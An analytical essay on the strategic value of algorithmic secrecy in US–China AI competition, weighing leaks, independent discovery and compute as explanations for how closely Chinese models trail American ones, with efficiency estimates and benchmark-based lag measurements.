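# The strategic value of algorithmic secrecy in US–China AI competition

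## What algorithmic secrets are

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. American companies have led for most of the time since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, with Chinese companies close behind. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in an American model and its appearance in a Chinese one, and strategists disagree about why it is short. Some blame leaks, arguing that American labs spend heavily to discover better ways of training AI models, fail to protect what they find, and so subsidise their rivals. Others answer that Chinese researchers make the same discoveries themselves or advance by other means, in which case tighter secrecy would extend the American lead by only months. The dispute affects how labs should guard their research and the case for securitization, which means treating work on frontier models (the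 most capable models at a given time) as a national-security matter, with vetting, secrecy rules and state protection.

### Definition and examples

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method, design choice or piece of know-how that makes AI models better or cheaper to train. Such secrets are a kind of algorithmic insight, which the American policy research organisation RAND defines in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) as "the novel techniques, methods, or design know-how that materially improve" the efficiency, performance or ease of deployment of AI systems, or some similar quality. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes computing power, raw datasets, finished models and public knowledge, such as the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network during training.

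A more efficient attention method would be an example of an algorithmic secret. Attention is the part of a language model that compares each word of a text with the other words. In its plain form, the computation grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the computation. A lab that finds a way to skip most of those comparisons without losing accuracy can process long documents with far less computation.

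Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Textbooks explain the principle, but a lab may keep its recipe secret: which tasks to use, how to check the answers automatically, and which settings keep training stable. A lab may also withhold its data mixture, meaning the proportions of web text, computer code, mathematics and machine-written examples in the training material, and the filters that remove poor-quality text. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the method of cleaning and mixing data as an insight, but exclude the dataset itself.

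### Secrets compared with chips, weights and outputs

A lab has other assets that a rival might want. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) or in chips. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model and is enough to run it. Outputs are what the model returns to its users.

| Asset | Size | Location | What a rival needs to get it |
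|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Physical machines, thousands to a cluster | Data centres | A seller, a smuggler or a cloud provider |
| Model weights | Up to terabytes | Servers that a lab can wall off | A break-in, and a way to move a very large file unnoticed |
| Model outputs | A few kilobytes per reply | On every customer's screen | An account and many queries |
| Algorithmic secrets | From one sentence to tens of thousands of lines of code | Code, documents, chat messages, the heads of staff | A conversation, a copied file or a new employee |

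The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at one or two bytes each, take up one or two terabytes, while a key idea may be short enough to explain in a phone call. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American lab Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Amodei was asking for government help against espionage, and the $100 million figure is his own. Experts at a RAND workshop made a similar point about size, telling Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as the transformer, the attention-based design behind nearly all current language models, could leak through casual talk at a party.

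Some secrets are much larger. A complete training pipeline may need tens of thousands of lines of code, and a thief who takes only part of it may not be able to make it work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list size as one of four properties that determine how exposed an insight is, along with how many employees need it for their work, what form it exists in, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. For example, any user could see that a model was reasoning at length before it answered, but a subtle training trick leaves no obvious trace. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend.

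Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately. A stolen method gives the thief nothing to run, but it can be applied to successive generations of models if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Anyone who has a model's weights can also work out some of its design, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

Data, algorithms and trained models are intangible, and one party's use of them does not stop another's. Chips are physical and countable, they cannot be copied like a file, and a few firms dominate several steps of their production. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that these traits make hardware the easiest input for governments to control.

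### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and it is the quantity that an algorithmic secret changes.

Suppose an American lab trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, a level that the largest training runs have probably passed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its private methods are three times as efficient as the published ones, so its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁶. A Chinese lab with half the physical compute and only the published methods has 0.5 × 10²⁶, a sixth as much. If it learns the American methods, its effective compute rises to 1.5 × 10²⁶ and the gap falls from sixfold to twofold without any additional chips. The remaining gap comes from hardware, and the Chinese lab could close it only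 by getting more compute or by finding better methods that the American lab lacks.

The yearly rate of improvement in efficiency is harder to estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year (2^1.5), which they round to threefold. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, has grown roughly fifteenfold a year.

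The newest estimate is slightly lower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a rate equivalent to about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from about 1.5 to 7.5. The main one uses the prices of open-weight models to estimate how fast the compute needed for inference (running a finished model) has fallen, at a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Inference compute is related to the cost of training but is not the same, and the data cover few models over a short period.

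Estimates for training alone tend to be higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale, then estimated how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same capability. Their central estimate is about sixfold less each year, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. The range is wide because the result depends heavily on how much capability extra compute adds, which they could measure only on three families of Meta's Llama models.

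Anson Ho, the first author, later raised his best guess to about tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. He says the evidence is shaky because outsiders often do not know how much compute was used to train a model, and because the estimates largely miss gains from post-training, the stage after a model has learned from bulk text. He thinks much of the measured progress may come from better data. He also concedes that one of his earlier papers assumed all labs had equally good software at any given time, which he now calls clearly false. That is a serious flaw when estimating the value of secrets, since a lab with valuable secrets has better software than its rivals.

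The highest figure, about sixtyfold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. The paper tracks the least training compute any model has so far used to match a given capability level. This is closer to the situation of a fast follower, a lab that reproduces an advance soon after another lab has shown it to be possible. But the figure averages quite different trends using subjective weights, so it is unreliable.

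Threefold a year is a fair figure for rough calculation, though there is a real chance that the true figure for training is two or three times higher. It covers the progress of the whole field, much of which was never secret. In the experiments behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and quantity of data, known as the Chinchilla result. Google and DeepMind published both advances. The experiments were small and did not cover better data or post-training, and the 2023 result is a long extrapolation from them, so unpublished gains could be larger than this breakdown suggests.

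### From publication to secrecy

American labs used to share most of their methods. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 disclosed the model's size and its data mixture, the share of training data from each source. The change became clear in March 2023, when OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, architecture, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid the raw reasoning from users, partly to protect the company's competitive advantage. Anthropic and Google now disclose similarly little about how they train their leading models. Outsiders therefore cannot list the current secrets, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate their categories with techniques from published papers.

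The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI. The Chinese developers mentioned most often are DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu AI, also called Z.ai (GLM), ByteDance, MiniMax and Tencent. Several of the Chinese labs release open-weight models with detailed technical reports, so for some years now Chinese labs have openly shared more about their methods than American labs have.

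The United States and its allies have used export controls to limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences, which it would normally refuse, for sales of the most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It extended the rules in October 2023 to cover chips that Nvidia, the leading maker, had redesigned to fall just under the limits, and in December 2024 it added the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Policy has since wavered. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had built for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision in the summer. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200.

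### Five routes by which a lead can shrink

A Chinese lab can close the distance to an American one in five ways.

- Theft or leaks. A spy, a hacker or a careless employee passes on a method, or the weights themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security against this, from ordinary good practice to isolated facilities.
- Hiring. Researchers who change employers take their knowledge with them, often quite lawfully. A confidentiality agreement can cover a document more easily than it can cover a researcher's sense of which experiments are worth running.
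- Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, stronger one. The follower gets some of the capability without learning how the leader produced it. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute.
- Access to chips. A lab can buy, smuggle or rent them, or use Chinese-made ones. This raises physical compute and leaves algorithmic efficiency where it was.
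- Independent invention. Researchers work a method out from published papers and their own experiments, sometimes with no more help than the knowledge that somebody else has managed it.

Tighter secrecy works directly against theft and leaks, and less well against hiring. A lab can obstruct distillation only by limiting what its paying customers can see or how much they can ask. Secrecy doesn't affect the supply of chips, and it can slow independent invention only by withholding hints. In practice, these routes are combined. For example, an engineer who joins a Chinese lab may remember part of a recipe, which colleagues then complete by experimenting on smuggled chips. An outside observer who sees only the finished model will struggle to tell how much each route contributed.

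## Rival explanations of China's progress in AI

Strategists offer three main explanations for how close Chinese labs have stayed to American ones: leaked methods, independent discovery and access to chips. Most accept that each plays some part but disagree about how much. The best-known argument for the leak explanation is *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He thought it plausible that AGI would arrive by 2027, and he feared that American labs were giving away the methods for building it.

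### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner did not number his steps, but the argument breaks down into five premises and a conclusion:

1. American labs hold, or soon will hold, unpublished advances worth 10 to 100 times more compute.
2. Chinese labs could not soon find these advances on their own.
3. The advances are leaking to China now.
4. China has, or can build, the compute to use them.
5. The labs can protect them at tolerable cost.
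6. Protecting them therefore matters more than chip controls.

**Premise 1** starts from the trend in algorithmic efficiency. In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner estimates that efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly 3.2-fold, which compounds to a factor of 10 in two years and 100 in four. From GPT-4 to the end of 2027, he expects a gain of one to three orders of magnitude, with two as his best guess. His annual rate is close to the threefold improvement that later estimates roughly support.

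But this is the speed at which the whole field improves, and a lead is the difference between two competitors. If American methods improve by *a* orders of magnitude a year and Chinese methods by *c*, the gap after *t* years is 10^((a − c)t), assuming the two sides start level. With *a* at 0.5, the gap depends heavily on how fast Chinese labs improve without any leaks:

| Chinese pace without leaks, as a share of the American pace | Gap after two years | Gap after four years |
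|---|---|---|
| None | 10× | 100× |
| Half | 3.2× | 10× |
| Three quarters | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| Equal | None | None |

A hundredfold lead would require Chinese labs to make no progress for four years, even from published research. Aschenbrenner also counts gains from "unhobbling", his term for techniques that bring out abilities a model already has. For example, human raters preferred a small model trained on human feedback to one more than 100 times its size without that training. However, OpenAI published that result, and Google published the work on step-by-step reasoning that he credits with more than a tenfold gain on mathematics problems. His examples show how much a new method can improve a model, but they are weak evidence of how long a method stays private.

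His better argument does not rely on the trend. In 2024 the labs were running short of internet text to train on, a limit he calls the data wall. He thought that extra compute would not help past that point, and that the labs would need a new method, probably built on reinforcement learning or machine-generated data. His example was AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human games and then improved by playing millions of games against itself. He argued that a country without an equivalent method for language models would be stuck, however many chips it had.

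The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2. In his chapter on China, Aschenbrenner expects Western labs to be well ahead by default, because they have much of the key talent and had made all the recent breakthroughs. Three months later OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which is close to the kind of advance he had predicted. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several other labs followed within months, sometimes using several times less compute. So if Chinese labs could not have found the method themselves, it must have reached them very quickly.

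Premise 2 also fits poorly with Aschenbrenner's answer to critics who say that a stolen recipe is useless without tacit knowledge, the practical skill nobody writes down. He replies that Chinese engineers already know how to run large training jobs, and that the recipe could be explained in a one-hour call. He is probably right, but then Chinese labs have to be good enough to use each secret almost immediately and not good enough to discover it themselves. This is possible, since discovery is harder than execution, but it makes premise 2 a narrower claim than it looks.

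The evidence for **premise 3** is poor security. Aschenbrenner describes thousands of people with access to important secrets, almost no background checks, work stored on easily hacked commercial software, and researchers gossiping at San Francisco parties. He has also heard from friends that ByteDance emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to recruit them. This shows that Chinese labs had opportunities to learn secrets, but not that any of them obtained a particular method and trained a model with it. Aschenbrenner also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who believed China was downloading all American AI research every night but called this an assumption.

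**Premise 4** was a forecast of what China could do once its leaders took AGI seriously. Aschenbrenner noted that Chinese factories could make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and that a Huawei chip built this way delivered perhaps two to three times less performance per dollar than Nvidia's equivalent, which he considered affordable. He also noted that over the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity-generating capacity as the United States has in total. He conceded that nobody knew how many 7-nanometre chips China could produce, and this has turned out to be the weak point of the forecast. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

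On **premise 5**, Aschenbrenner argues that only dozens of people need the implementation details of any one breakthrough, so a lab can vet them, separate them from other teams and monitor them. Quantitative trading firms keep their secrets, even though these would also fit into an hour's conversation. If security measures slowed research by 10%, he says, a national edge advancing at 90% speed would still be better than none. This assumes that without the measures everything leaks at once. Even then, the measures widen the American lead only if Chinese labs working alone would improve at less than 90% of the full American pace. The 10% is only illustrative, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways of attacking a lab's insights, so closing them could slow research by more. Aschenbrenner thinks labs would need the government's help against the most determined state attackers.

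He estimates that chip controls raise China's compute costs perhaps threefold, far less than the factor of 10 to 100 he assigns to secrets. But if Chinese labs would improve at half the American pace without leaks, two years of perfect secrecy would be worth about a factor of three, the same as chip controls.

### The AI 2027 security forecast

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) quantifies the leak of algorithmic secrets. It was published in April 2025 to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027. It uses RAND's five classes of attacker, from hobbyists with $1,000 to top-priority state operations with budgets of up to $1 billion, and defines a matching scale of secrets security. A lab reaches a given level if it has a 95% chance of preventing that class of attacker from obtaining more than 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes of information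 from the past month.

Dean thinks algorithmic secrets are much harder to defend than model weights because they are so much smaller. He says stealing them needs around a million times less bandwidth, though his own figures, 1 kilobyte (about 150 words of plain text) for secrets and two terabytes for weights, imply a ratio of about two billion. He suggests that in early 2025 a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to steal them.

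Dean then estimates how many insiders are passing information to the other side, as spies or under coercion. He assumes the leading American company had about 1,000 employees with broad access in 2024, growing to around 2,000 through 2026. He starts the compromised share at 0.5%, or about 5 people, which he considers roughly in line with the rate of spies among the Manhattan Project's thousand most important staff. In his estimate, the share peaks at 1% in 2026, or about 20 people. He forecasts that by mid-2027 the company will have cut access to about 200 people, probably including one spy.

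These are assumptions based on one historical example and informed by anonymous polls at security workshops. They also support Aschenbrenner less than one might expect. In Dean's scenario, China has several informants inside the leading American lab but stays about six months behind until early 2027, when it narrows the gap by stealing model weights. So even a forecaster who assumes heavy leakage does not expect stolen methods alone to let China catch up.

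### The case for independent discovery

The opposing argument can be set out the same way, although none of the writers cited here makes all of it:

1. Researchers who start from the same published work and face the same problems tend to find the same solutions.
2. China has enough strong researchers to do this.
3. Knowing that something works is half the secret, and a product launch gives that half away.
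4. Secrecy therefore delays Chinese labs by months.

Evidence for the first step comes from outside the US–China rivalry. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team, working from limited public information, came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. The method was not entirely secret, so the case gives only a rough idea of what a determined group can do.

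*We Trained China's AI Researchers*, written by Stanford students in the *Stanford Review*, attributes China's progress to talent. It rejects the view that China cannot innovate on its own, so guarding American secrets is enough. American papers outnumbered Chinese ones five to one at ICLR, a leading AI conference, in 2021, but the numbers were almost equal by 2025. Helen Toner, who runs a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security and once sat on OpenAI's board, takes a similar view with more reservations in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). She called Chinese AI scientists "genuinely innovative" and warned against basing policy on theft as the sole explanation, but she still wants the labs better protected.

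Aschenbrenner would answer that conference papers are the wrong measure, because he thinks nearly all frontier progress now happens inside labs that no longer publish. He has a point, since the ICLR figures show that China has many able researchers but not whether they know what OpenAI knows. The Stanford authors also say that many of China's leading AI researchers trained at American universities and took "the tacit art of doing research" home. Lab security could not have prevented that transfer of knowledge.

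The third step has a nuclear precedent. After 1945, American officials disagreed about how much they could safely disclose about the atomic bomb. A historian quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* says that General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, cared most about the advanced technical details, while his opponents stressed how much time a rival would save by knowing the general outline. Epoch AI describes a similar "four minute mile" effect in AI, in which, after one lab succeeds, others know the goal is reachable and put their effort into it.

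Aschenbrenner also draws on nuclear history, but his example supports secrecy. In 1940 Enrico Fermi reluctantly withheld his measurements showing that graphite could work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then measured graphite incorrectly, with no published figure to check against, and the German project turned to heavy water. On this account, withholding Fermi's result delayed a rival by years. Secrecy may have worked in that case because the Germans had no working reactor to look at, whereas competitors can see from a publicly sold reasoning model that the approach works.

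Whether rediscovery limits the benefit of secrecy to a delay of months is an empirical question, and the answer varies by method. Lawfare's podcast *Can China Fast Follow on AI Forever?*, with Alessio Fanelli and Shawn Wang, who host a show for AI engineers, discusses both how the top labs' "secret sauce" spreads into newsletters and why open models will probably always trail closed ones. If methods become semi-public that quickly, an intelligence service has little to add.

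### The case that compute decides

Epoch AI gives the clearest statement of the third position:

1. Labs with more compute build better models.
2. A gain in efficiency changes the ranking only if one side gets more from it than the other.
3. Inventing and copying methods help both sides, and training on a rival's outputs helps the follower, though probably not enough to offset a tenfold shortage of compute.
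4. The gap in capability therefore follows the gap in compute.

If both sides benefit equally from an algorithmic improvement, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. Epoch AI also argues that compute-poor labs have no advantage at inventing these improvements. Testing whether a method works on large models takes a lot of compute, and labs spend most of their compute on such experiments. Some methods, including the transformer, bring larger gains in larger training runs. Compute-rich labs can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

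An objection in Aschenbrenner's favor is that if experiments are the biggest expense, leaked results would save a follower a great deal of money. A list of things that failed would be nearly as useful as the method that worked. Epoch AI replies that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so whatever information reaches them has not removed that expense. It adds that a lab that learned a method instantly would still need perhaps three months to train a new model with it, while the leader moved on.

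The compute explanation is a judgement based on patchy data, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Epoch only weakly guesses that the overall compute gap between the two countries has stayed about the same, and that this is why Chinese models have not fallen much further behind. The largest training runs have not always produced the best models in either country. Still, Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening, which the compute explanation predicts will happen as American companies open much larger data centres.

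### Aschenbrenner's forecasts two years on

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would leak the key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but the forecast cannot be checked. Toner's list of known thefts includes a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messages and Linwei Ding's theft of material from Google in 2022 and 2023, both of which came before the forecast. The only case on her list from the forecast period, an April 2026 breach at the data supplier Mercor, involved training data. None of the listed cases shows that a key method reached a Chinese lab during that period.

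The lack of public evidence that China stole key breakthroughs means little. Ding's conviction came in January 2026, more than two years after the thefts, and a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace. Nobody outside the labs can say which breakthroughs mattered most, so even a confirmed leak might not show how much theft contributed to China's progress.

Aschenbrenner's other forecast was that gaps would grow far wider between labs, between countries, and between closed and open models, with a few American labs holding leads worth 10 or 100 times more compute. On public measures this has mostly not happened. Epoch AI finds a roughly constant lag for open models, and Chinese labs have not fallen far behind the frontier. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), a forum post drafted with AI help, puts the best open-weight models three to six months behind and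 judges that he was wrong to expect open models to fade. A commenter objected that the best closed models are still far enough ahead to have a real advantage. Harris's *How did Leopold do?* (2026), which relied on an AI model for its analysis, concludes that Aschenbrenner missed both China's independent innovation and the success of open models. Neither post is strong evidence, but both agree with Epoch AI about the open-model gap.

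Aschenbrenner wrote that the American labs would pull far ahead "unless they instantly leak the algorithmic secrets". A wider gap would have shown that secrets are valuable. The gap has not widened, but a defender of his theory can say that the secrets leaked. The size of the gap therefore cannot test his theory without separate evidence about how methods spread.

### What would tell the explanations apart

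Timing and detail would provide better evidence. If a Chinese lab used an American method before the American lab had released any product based on it, neither a public hint nor training on the product's outputs could explain the match. Independent invention could still explain it, so a matching mistake or arbitrary setting would be stronger evidence than a matching idea. Two teams may discover that the same technique works, but they are unlikely to choose the same odd constant by chance.

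| Explanation | Observations that would favour it | Observations that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Chinese models share arbitrary unpublished details with American ones; the lag grows after American labs tighten security | The lag stays the same after a real tightening |
| Independent discovery | Chinese labs publish useful methods first; their records show failed attempts before a success; their solutions differ in form from the American ones | Chinese progress stalls when publication and staff movement dry up |
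| Compute | The lag follows the ratio of American to Chinese compute; labs with more chips beat labs with better methods | A lab with a tenth of the compute stays level across many kinds of task for years |

American labs also keep secrets from one another, so the spread of methods among them is a useful comparison. If a method spreads from OpenAI to Google or Anthropic about as fast as it spreads to Alibaba, Chinese espionage is not needed to explain how quickly Alibaba got it, although gossip and hiring may be needed to explain how quickly the American labs did. If it reaches American rivals much more slowly than Chinese ones, theft becomes the more likely explanation.

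Tighter security at American labs would test these explanations most directly, but the result may be hard to interpret. Epoch AI expects export controls and the American building boom to keep Chinese labs short of compute for the next two or three years. If American labs also lock down their research during that period and China's lag grows, both Aschenbrenner and those who emphasize compute will take it as support for their explanation. The cleanest test would be for one lab to tighten security while its American competitors do not, and then to compare how long each lab's new methods take to appear in China.

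## How far Chinese models trail American ones

All three explanations start from the observation that Chinese models trail American ones by some months. Estimates of the lag vary widely, even for a single model. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated lags for the same model ranging from 1.2 to 11 months.

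### How to measure a lag

Because labs release models weeks or months apart, a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. Counting from the release of the newer, stronger American model understates the lag, because the Chinese model has not matched it, while counting from the older, weaker one overstates the lag, because the Chinese model has already passed it. An analyst can also fit a line through each country's best scores over time and measure how many months separate the lines. This avoids relying on any single release but is slow to show a real change of pace.

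These methods all measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models are at now. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long China will need to match today's best American model.

The choice of index matters too. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of tests, with 58% of the weight on agent tasks (in which a model uses tools over many steps) and short coding problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, estimates a single underlying ability for each model from many benchmarks, allowing for how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. For Kimi K3, scaling01 got these results:

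| Method | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Since the American model just above Kimi K3 | 1.2 months | 4.4 months |
| Since the American model just below it | 1.6 months | 5.3 months |
| Between fitted trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Forecast wait for a Chinese match to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Not calculated | 11 months |

On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 falls between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, both released less than two months before it. On ECI it falls between two OpenAI models from February and March, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. The choice of index therefore changes the measured lag by more than three months, compared with less than two for the choice between backward-looking methods. ECI is the better guide to general ability because nobody sets its weights by hand. But its score for Kimi K3 was preliminary, relied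 partly on Moonshot's own test results, and had a 90% interval wide enough to include the scores of several American models.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Between Chinese releases the lag grows by a day every day, and it drops when a better Chinese model appears. Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 months on 16 July would have grown to about seven by early October if no stronger Chinese model had followed. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, while government testers usually compare release dates, which measures the lag when it is smallest.

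### The general measures

Epoch AI compared Chinese and American models from 2023 to the end of 2025. For each day, it measured how long ago the best American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

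Epoch AI's newer figure is lower, at four months, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones from January to May 2026, whatever their country. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open, so the two comparisons overlap heavily. Epoch AI also used a more generous matching rule. It resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model to have the higher score outright raises the lag to six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

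The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar answer from its own tests. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks covering cyber tasks, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using a method from school testing that estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. A model with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1, so it has an even chance when the task's difficulty equals its ability.

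On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5, released one day before V4 Pro, had about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. CAISI judged V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. In July, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) placed that model level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

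CAISI's estimates call for caution because it belongs to one of the two competing governments. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and its figures are close to Epoch AI's. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, based on outside data.

The smallest gap is on Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Each model gets a rating much like a chess player's. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. With ratings around 1,500, that is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. The percentage gap in ratings means little because the scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink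 the percentage without changing any votes.

That lead is real but hard to convert into months. Voters also reward good answers to ordinary questions, which older models may already handle well. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), Kimi K3 tied OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking.

### Lags by capability

The gap between Chinese and American models varies widely by type of task, which a single average hides. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) provides the best evidence on hacking. The table combines its results with other recent comparisons. "More than" means the Chinese model failed to match an American model of that age.

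| Capability | Chinese model | Result | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School-contest mathematics | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 96–99% on three contests; GPT-5.5 scored 96–100% | None measurable | CAISI |
| Research-level mathematics | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Below GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath | More than 7 months | scaling01 |
| Abstract reasoning | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 46% on ARC-AGI-2; Opus 4.6 scored 63% | More than 2 months | CAISI |
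| Web-page coding, by user vote | Kimi K3 | First in Arena's ranking | None | Axios |
| Coding agents, private test | GLM-5.2 | 42% on PortBench; Opus 4.6 scored 60% | More than 4 months | CAISI |
| Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 | 4 months | UK AISI |
| Long cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |
| Price at equal quality | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks | None, with a slight Chinese lead | CAISI |
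| Video generation | None tested | Outside all of these test suites | No estimate | |

Leading models from both countries now answer nearly every school-contest mathematics question correctly, so those tests hide the gap between them. To score that well, GLM-5.2 needed a prompt that Z.ai had designed for the tests, and CAISI found its scores 5 to 10% lower without it. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of much harder problems, still separates the models, and Kimi K3 trailed an American model seven months older on it.

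In coding, Chinese models also trail by more on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 74%, close to Opus 4.6's 79%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, the two Chinese models scored 42% and 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6. The two Chinese models' PortBench scores are within each other's margin of error, so the newer model showed no clear improvement over the older one on the private test.

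UK AISI tested cyber skills with 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and GLM-5.2 matched the best American models of four months earlier at every level. The lag was longer on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours and is the closest thing in the table to a test of long tasks. UK AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and a model may stall through poor planning as well as poor hacking. It measured a cyber lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the 2026 figure of four to seven months suggests the gap has narrowed somewhat.

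That narrower lag does not reflect the largest recent American advances. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, were among the biggest jumps in cyber ability UK AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump. Kimi K3 then gave a first indication of how quickly China might follow. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven.

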